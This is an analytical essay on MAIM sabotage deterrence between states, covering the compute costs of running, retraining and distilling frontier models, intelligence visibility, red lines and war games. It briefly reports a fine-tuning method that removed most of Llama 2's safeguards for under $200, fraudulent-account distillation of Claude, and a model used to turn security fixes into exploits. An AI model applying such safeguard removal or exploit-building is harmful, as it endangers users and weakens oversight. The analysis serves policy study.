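A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators has 640 gigabytes of memory. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the official four-bit file takes up about 610 gigabytes, which would leave only about 30 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The file is larger than four bits per weight would require, probably mostly because the format adds a scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings each weight to four and a half bits.

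Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, which have more than twice as much memory each. Older chips can probably run the model too. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running the previous model, says that four-bit weights save memory on older chips but don't make them faster.

A desktop computer can run a more heavily compressed version. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) describes a 298-gigabyte version and reports that the model has run on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, writing about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens of reasoning would take about 18 hours. The computer cost about $9,500 at its 2025 launch. Lautier notes that nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses when compressed this heavily.

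### Adapting the weights

Further training can make a copied model better at particular tasks or remove its safeguards. The cost depends on how much the new owner wants to change. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the post-training of DeepSeek's V3 model at 5,000 accelerator-hours, or $10,000. DeepSeek later turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and said in 2025 that this had cost another $294,000 in accelerator time.

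Mistral's changes were probably more expensive. It released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and then spent three weeks on reinforcement learning. Mistral says this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. Lautier reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 accelerators. If it used all of them for the full three weeks, the work took 1.9 million accelerator-hours and would have cost nearly $4 million at DeepSeek's price. The actual cost could be higher, because newer chips cost more to rent, or lower, because Mistral may have used only some of the accelerators.

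Adapting every weight takes much more memory than running the model. At 12 to 16 bytes per weight, the model and its training records need at least 12.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 of the eight-accelerator servers. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used this method to remove most of the safeguards from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on a single accelerator, for less than $200.

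### Training the same model again

This calculation assumes 30 trillion tokens of training data and uses the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, counting only the active weights:

operations = 6 × 52 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴

Suppose each accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. DeepSeek's published figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ for V3, so this is slightly generous. Eight accelerators would do 3.2 × 10¹⁵, and the training time would be:

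time = 9.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 billion seconds ≈ 93 years

A server that can run the model would therefore need most of a century to train it, even if it had enough memory. At the same speed per accelerator, Mistral's 3,800 accelerators could do the training in 71 days, and probably less because they are newer. The run would take 6.5 million accelerator-hours and cost $13 million at $2 an hour. A national programme could easily afford that, but it could do the run only if it still had a few thousand working accelerators in one place.

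### What the cheap replications leave out

DeepSeek gave the full cost of training V3 as $5.576 million, for 2.788 million accelerator-hours, and warned that this left out earlier research and test runs. Many readers still took it as the price of building a frontier model. The figure is also a rental price, and buying the 2,048 accelerators at, say, $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* says the published figure is probably only a small part of the full bill. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in all, though it used them for much more than V3.

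A country recovering from sabotage can skip most of the research and pay only for the final run if its developers have kept their notes, code and staff. An outsider starting from the published paper has to work out much more. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had implemented DeepSeek's many technical optimisations well.

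Some low-budget reasoning models have even more misleading prices. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model called s1 on just 1,000 worked examples and reported that it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 accelerators, which would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's rate. But they started with a 32-billion-weight model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, Alibaba's training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The worked examples came from one of Google's models. The $14 covers only the last training step and excludes what Alibaba and Google spent on their models.

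Copying an idea can still be quick. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before the details were public. The copy scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. A rival that knows an approach works can stop using accelerators on the alternatives.

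### Distillation

DeepSeek has published the clearest example of distillation. It used R1 to write about 800,000 worked answers, or four billion tokens, and trained several smaller models on them. The percentages below, which Epoch AI reproduces, are scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and postgraduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
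|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-weight model came fairly close to R1's performance with about a twentieth as many weights. One pass through the data would have cost roughly $1,100 in accelerator time. An outsider who bought four billion tokens at Mistral AI's current price of $2.10 per million would pay another $8,400. The smallest model fell much further short of R1, especially on the harder tests. Alibaba had already done the expensive pre-training for all of these models.

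These tests are narrow. Epoch AI looked for evidence on broader ability, and the little it found suggests that distillation can cut the computing needed severalfold. Epoch AI doubts that a company could make up a tenfold disadvantage this way. Reasoning well across many kinds of task seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning as well. A distilled model may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use.

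In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

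None of the three companies had publicly answered the accusations when TechInformed reported on them. DeepSeek had denied a similar claim about OpenAI's models the year before, telling the reviewers of a paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. But it accepted that the web pages it used for pre-training might contain text written by other companies' AI.

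Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China. It has not published the account records, so outsiders cannot check the numbers. It objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, but it describes distillation itself as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) discussed where standard industry practice begins.

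Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how much the companies gained. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens, less than half as many as it used to distil R1. MiniMax would have collected more than 100 billion, which could have made a real difference to its post-training. Anthropic's better models typically cost $15 to $25 per million tokens at the time, so 100 billion tokens would have cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million.

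Moonshot's later success is hard to explain by distillation alone. Interconnects calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 the strongest open model ever released and argues that distillation from American models contributed little, if anything. It credits improvements in Moonshot's data, algorithms and training environments. But Anthropic says the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Nobody outside the companies has the training records that could settle this.

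### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's figure of a four-month lag for open-weight models is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag grew to six months.

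The average gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index. At the usual rise of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, so four months is the optimistic end of the range. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and because the leading companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

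The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous of these. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Kimi K3's scores on general tests don't contradict Amodei's claim, which was only about the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

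These models are also useful outside tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An attack on Z.ai's data centres would not take that ability away from people who have already downloaded the model.

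Small models lag further behind the frontier. In text from August 2025 preserved by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

### How fast do computing requirements fall?

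Researchers keep finding ways to train models to the same level of ability with less computing, but estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI puts the factor at about six, based on its index. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete, but one step in the calculation depends on only two families of models.

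Results from direct comparisons between individual models vary far more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports factors of two to 400 a year, with a median of about ten, and calls the method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60 across several estimates.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much improved methods help the leaders, while others measure how cheaply followers can reach a level already achieved. Followers' costs should fall faster, because they can distil the leader's model and avoid the leader's mistakes. The second measure better fits a country recovering from sabotage, but its estimates are also the least certain.

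The next table shows how much the choice of rate changes the time a single eight-accelerator server would need to train a model as capable as the one in the worked example.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 93 years | 31 years | 10 years |
| 6 times | 93 years | 15 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 93 years | 19 months | 9 days |

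The last row is hard to believe as a forecast for such a capable model. If it were right, any company with one server could reproduce a near-frontier model two years later, and limits on chip sales would soon become ineffective.

The savings from new methods may also be smaller than the averages suggest for a programme reduced to a few small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured progress may come from using more computing power. It also concludes that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older model researchers use for comparison.

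### Running enough copies for research

A spy needs only one copy of a stolen model to study it, but a developer that wants AI to speed up its research needs thousands of copies working at once, so the number of surviving accelerators matters for that use.

The eight-accelerator server in the example could run only four research tasks at once if each used 100,000 tokens of working text. Each token takes 70 kilobytes of memory in DeepSeek-V3, and at that rate the spare 30 gigabytes would hold about 430,000 tokens. Servers with more memory could run many more tasks.

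Newer equipment could run far more copies. NVIDIA says that its GB200 racks can produce more than five million tokens a second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, at 40 tokens a second for each user, which is enough for 125,000 copies per megawatt. But NVIDIA sells the racks, its figure is for a smaller model than Large 4, and long research tasks would probably reduce the number a great deal. A tenth of it would still be 12,500 copies on one megawatt of equipment, which would cost about $32 million at the price per megawatt of Alibaba's Zhangbei site.

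Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year because of competition, better chips and better methods.

A national programme could therefore lose most of its accelerators and still run thousands of copies of a model as researchers, but it would have little computing power left for their experiments. Epoch AI reports that developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, and an accelerator that is running a copy can't also test the copy's ideas. A programme that fell from 750 megawatts to ten would have to divide about a seventy-fifth of its former capacity between running copies and testing their ideas. A rival with its capacity intact could use its own models to pull further ahead.

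### What is left for a saboteur to destroy?

An attack on a data centre achieves the most if it comes before training finishes. Afterwards, the owner can restart the model from a stored copy on any suitable servers. If the company has published the weights, as Mistral has, or thieves have stolen them, the attacker can't hope to find every copy.

An attack before training finishes can still cause a long delay, but the delay shortens as better methods reduce the computing needed. Suppose a country is about to start a 90-day training run when it loses nine-tenths of its accelerators and can't replace them. If it started at once on the remaining tenth, the run would take 900 days, or about 30 months. If it first spent a year improving its methods and cut the computing needed by a factor of six, the run would take 150 days, and the model would be ready about 17 months after the attack. With a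 factor of three, it would be ready after about 22 months. In either case, the country could still lose a lead of several months.

The country could shorten the delay further by starting with the best open-weight model, which would put it roughly four to seven months behind the frontier as soon as it had installed the file. Distillation might then close part of the gap. If Chinese companies continued to publish their best weights after China had sabotaged an American project, they would help the Americans recover. If American companies still sold access to their models after an American attack on China, Chinese developers could learn from the outputs. A saboteur that wanted to keep its advantage would therefore have to stop its own companies from publishing or selling their best models, and those companies would lose their customers.

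This kind of recovery depends on the leading developers giving others access to their models. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, as supporters of MAIM fear, rivals could not download or distil it, and would have to steal the weights or do the research themselves.

A country also can't build the next frontier model just by copying existing ones. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 1,000 years on the eight-accelerator server, and about two years on 3,800 accelerators each running at the same speed. A country that had lost its large sites could keep using the models it had and catch up with older ones, but it would need new sites to compete for the lead.

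## Would a saboteur know what to hit, and could the threat alone deter?

Once training has finished, an attack on a data centre leaves the model intact, so a saboteur has to act earlier. That requires good information about work inside another country's guarded buildings. A government that hopes to deter a rival without attacking must also convince the rival that it has this information and would use it.

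### What can outsiders see?

A saboteur has to find out which project matters most, how far along it is, when to act and whether the attack worked, but only some of the evidence is openly visible.

| What the saboteur needs to know | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which project matters most | Buildings, power lines, chip purchases, where leading researchers work | What the owner uses each site for |
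| How far it has got | Released models and published papers | New methods, unreleased models, internal test results |
| When to act | Rapid expansion of a site | Whether AI systems have taken over the research |
| Whether the attack worked | Smoke, a blackout, a late release | Whether the run is sound and which checkpoints survive |

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres partly from satellite photographs and building permits. But a site looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

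Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and photographs can't reveal them. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, even though DeepSeek had published a detailed report on the underlying model only weeks before. A secret project would be harder to follow than this partly public one.

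Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to monitor in this respect, because a test explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists "threshold observability" among the limits of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Even so, American analysts expected the first Soviet nuclear test four years later than it happened.

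Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack by mistake, or miss a new method altogether and do nothing. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, only one of them dangerous, and that analysts recognise a dangerous project 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. On average they would flag 2.7 projects, and each would have only a 30% chance of being the dangerous one. To be 90% sure that a flagged project was dangerous, they could wrongly flag only about one harmless project in 200.

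A saboteur also needs to know whether its attack worked. International inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months, yet specialists still disagree about what Stuxnet achieved. Nobody inspects AI data centres like this. A saboteur that could not tell whether it had spoiled a training run might stop too soon, or attack again and give itself away.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Intelligence services will spy on rival AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and frightened governments may attack on bad evidence. They think MAIM would reduce the danger because it encourages governments to discuss red lines and accept inspections. They mention ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

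They are right that dropping MAIM would not make rival projects any easier to see. But when governments follow a doctrine of acting on what they see, each mistake does more harm. Inspections would help, if states allowed them. David Abecassis, in the essay that MIRI published, finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something else instead, such as unrelated industries, but he thinks that states would resist such blackmail.

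Arnold adds that spying is itself provocative. An agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the victim cannot tell whether the spying is meant to keep the peace or to catch up.

### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A developer can approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis makes the same point about automated research, where each new model helps human researchers a little more than the last. A company can also get closer to automating AI research without aiming to, by building a better general programming model.

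In Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the idea goes further.

Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. New discoveries would also take years to test and manufacture. On this view, no single moment would give one country absolute power, and a rival would have no obvious time to strike.

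Hendrycks has proposed a red line. In a post that Abecassis quotes, he gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He says this would probably take months to produce superintelligence and would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Abecassis answers that it might take only days or weeks, and that a government that waits until such systems are running would be acting at the last possible moment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, though they don't say which projections they mean. They add that if the process proved too fast, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

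They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws work with vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could begin with a rough threshold and clarify it in talks, and if talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. But they agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold.

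The grid example is weaker than it looks, because a state that blacks out American cities knows it has attacked someone, whereas a company that automates its research may think it is simply carrying on with its business. The generals' threat is also aimed at saboteurs, so if vague threats of nuclear retaliation deter attacks on the grid, they may also deter attacks on AI data centres.

The claim about timing is more persuasive. Suppose automated research would need six months to produce superintelligence. If a rival took two months to notice it, one to confirm it and one to agree on a response, it would have two months left to act. The operations against Ukraine that Maschmeyer studied took between three and 31 months to prepare, so the rival would need to have done most of the preparation already. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to have done so, because military cyber units routinely prepare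 such attacks. If the research took only six weeks, even a well-prepared rival would be too late.

Without a spy inside the company, it is harder to accept that a handover of research from people to AI would be "discernible". One megawatt could run thousands of copies of a large model, and frontier sites draw hundreds of megawatts. The experiments those copies designed would use far more power, but so do experiments designed by people. Satellite images would probably show no change on the day of the handover, while someone who could read the company's internal messages might notice at once.

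The critics' objections also conflict. Arnold and Abecassis fear a change too fast for a rival to stop, while Mazarr expects one too gradual to have a clear moment of danger. MAIM works best when progress is sudden enough to frighten a government but slow enough for it to respond.

### How effective does the threat have to be?

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm elsewhere so that even success is not worth it. MAIM begins with denial, but he doubts that this would be effective enough, because developers would notice a spoiled run and restart it, and an attack on hardware would probably miss much of the equipment. A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for world power or its own survival.

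*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up to avoid sabotage or suffers the sabotage, so it might as well continue and take the chance.

A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let V be the value of winning, F the value of the outcome if sabotage succeeds, H the value of holding back, and c the extra cost of going ahead, including any punishment. If p is the chance that sabotage defeats the project, going ahead is worth:

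(1 − p) × V + p × F − c

The threat deters if this is less than H, so the chance of successful sabotage has to be more than:

p = (V − c − H) ÷ (V − F)

The values below are invented, with winning set at 100.

| Situation | H | F | c | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back means losing the whole programme | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| Holding back leaves ordinary AI work intact | 40 | 0 | 5 | 55% |
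| Holding back loses everything, but going ahead brings heavy punishment | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| The state expects its rival to win if it doesn't | −50 | −50 | 5 | 97% |

If a state would lose as much by holding back as by being sabotaged, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if the sabotage is nearly certain to succeed. A less certain threat can be enough when the state would keep something valuable by holding back, as long as the risk of losing it outweighs the possible gain from going ahead. This favours the narrow red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, because a state could avoid fully automated research and still build and sell useful AI.

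It also shows a drawback of the alternative Abecassis prefers. He would set the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power, because outsiders can see these activities. But the earlier the line, the more a state gives up by respecting it, and the more reliable the sabotage has to be.

Frightened governments are the hardest to deter. The state in the last row thinks its rival will win if it holds back, so it will gamble on poor odds. A credible promise of restraint from the rival could change its mind. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion. In the paper's illustrative figures, a country gains nothing by racing alone, but it still does better to race if its opponent does.

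Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would give its rivals a clear warning. Isolation alone could delay a two-year programme by months, even without an attack. This answers the objection that an imperfect threat is useless, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter every state.

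It is also uncertain whether a saboteur would act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and a 60% chance of a serious delay if it did. Together, these give a roughly 42% chance that China would both see the danger and do enough to cause a serious delay. Both estimates are personal judgements, but they suggest that an American government could reasonably fear Chinese sabotage without being sure of it.

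### Who would take the blame, and what would they risk?

Wildeford and Delaney think the risk of retaliation might deter a saboteur before the threat of sabotage deterred anyone else. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, including "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on its people or infrastructure. They take this to cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

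The 2018 review does not mention AI data centres. A spoiled training run would hardly count as an extreme circumstance, though a missile strike on Indiana might. The 2022 review left open a nuclear response to a narrow range of other very serious attacks. Russia's doctrine, revised in 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so an American saboteur would have more reason to fear a conventional or cyber response than a nuclear one.

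The United States has no policy setting out how it would respond to a state that sabotaged an AI company. Gekker and colleagues think this encourages attacks, and the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important measure. They suggest a detailed classified policy with a vaguer public version, and responses such as sanctions. They also see a risk in announcing a policy, because a government that declares its data centres strategic shows its enemies which targets to attack.

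Such a policy would work against MAIM, because the more certain the United States made its retaliation, the less credible a threat to sabotage its projects would be. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM calls this "effective hardening" and concedes that it is plausible, though destabilising.

A saboteur might hope to stay anonymous. Gekker and colleagues say that the American government usually works out who was behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove in public. It took less than a month to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, but about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, the destructive 2017 malware. Eight months would be a long time if rival AI programmes were only months apart. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution even harder, because it could imitate the coding style of another country's hackers.

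Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these objections judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, whereas sabotage does the same damage to a project whether or not its owner knows who caused it. This is a good answer about deterring the developer, but it doesn't remove the saboteur's risk, and the victim could still blame the wrong country.

They also dispute who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage to prevent it is self-defence. They accept that most governments don't yet see building superintelligence as a hostile act, but expect opinion to change as officials learn more, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the first state to sabotage a rival would have to act under the norms of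 the time.

Mazarr says that in an overt attack, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit them all, since a few sites hold much of the newest equipment, but would have to identify correctly which few mattered.

### Models and war games

Governments have never tested MAIM openly, so most of the evidence comes from theory and exercises. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. If they play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best to sabotage the other whatever the other does, although both would grow faster if they cooperated.

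In that game the threat of sabotage doesn't prevent conflict, because both sides carry it out. The result depends on the payoffs Root chose and on the game having only one round. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can answer cooperation with cooperation.

An online critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is too strong as a general claim, since every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one. The critique may still be right that miscalculation would be common.

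Abecassis has taken part in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a race between governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both programmes, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop one. He calls the sample limited. The players' success also depended on what the organisers thought sabotage could do, so the exercises are better evidence of what people are tempted to try than of whether it would work.

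RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players faced a large cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI agent. They wanted to know quickly who was responsible before choosing a response, but many thought existing capabilities would not be enough. A government whose training run failed in a crisis could face a similar question, and the cause might also be an ordinary software fault.

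Direct communication between governments would help here. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use these to explain an accident or discuss a red line, but a state that had carried out sabotage would have good reason to deny it there.

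### What happens when a project disappears from view?

Isolation makes a project harder to damage and harder to understand. A rival that has lost its spies and its access to the network can still see the building and the power lines, and new guards and shielding may suggest that the owner keeps its most important work there. But the rival no longer knows how far that work has progressed.

This leaves the rival with worse choices. If isolation cut the chance of successful covert sabotage from 60% to 10%, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter a state even in the most favourable row of the table above. Deterrence would then rest on missiles, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that one side might fire them at the wrong data centre because the other had begun to hide its work. This could happen even if only one state lost its covert options, because that state might see missiles as its only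 way to survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, well-aimed damage even in wartime, so some states may already be in that position.

Hendrycks and Khoja share this fear. They say a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They therefore advise states against drastically hardening their AI projects, and they expect a secretive, heavily protected race to cause panic. The argument is persuasive, but following their advice would require the leading state to trust its rivals not to abuse its weaker defences.

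Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that it could not destroy the other's forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on keeping such strikes possible. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to hide, disperse and harden their own. He also wants the best possible intelligence on China's progress. Concealment and intelligence-gathering conflict if both countries pursue them, because each would be trying to find what the other was hiding.

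The comparison with protected nuclear forces is also imperfect, because a submarine that can survive an attack preserves the ability to retaliate, while a protected AI project might produce something that makes retaliation impossible. How much this frightens a rival depends on whether it trusts its own weapons to survive. Delaney argues that a state can air-gap its nuclear command systems, and that even an ingenious attack on its arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. A government that believed this could tolerate a rival's isolated project, but one that doubted it might feel it had to act while it still could.

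The risk of attack could therefore be highest before the isolated site opens. In early 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved enrichment into a plant under a mountain at Fordow. Israel did not attack then, and American bombers struck the plant in June 2025. Protecting a site can create pressure to attack it early, though Israel resisted that pressure for 13 years. A rival that expected superintelligence within two years would have less time to wait.

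Outside inspectors could make an isolated project less frightening to rivals without connecting it to the internet. They might check how many accelerators the site holds and what kind of work the accelerators are doing. But inspectors' access could also be used for spying or sabotage. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government that had spent billions keeping spies out would want proof that the inspectors' equipment could measure the work without copying or altering it.
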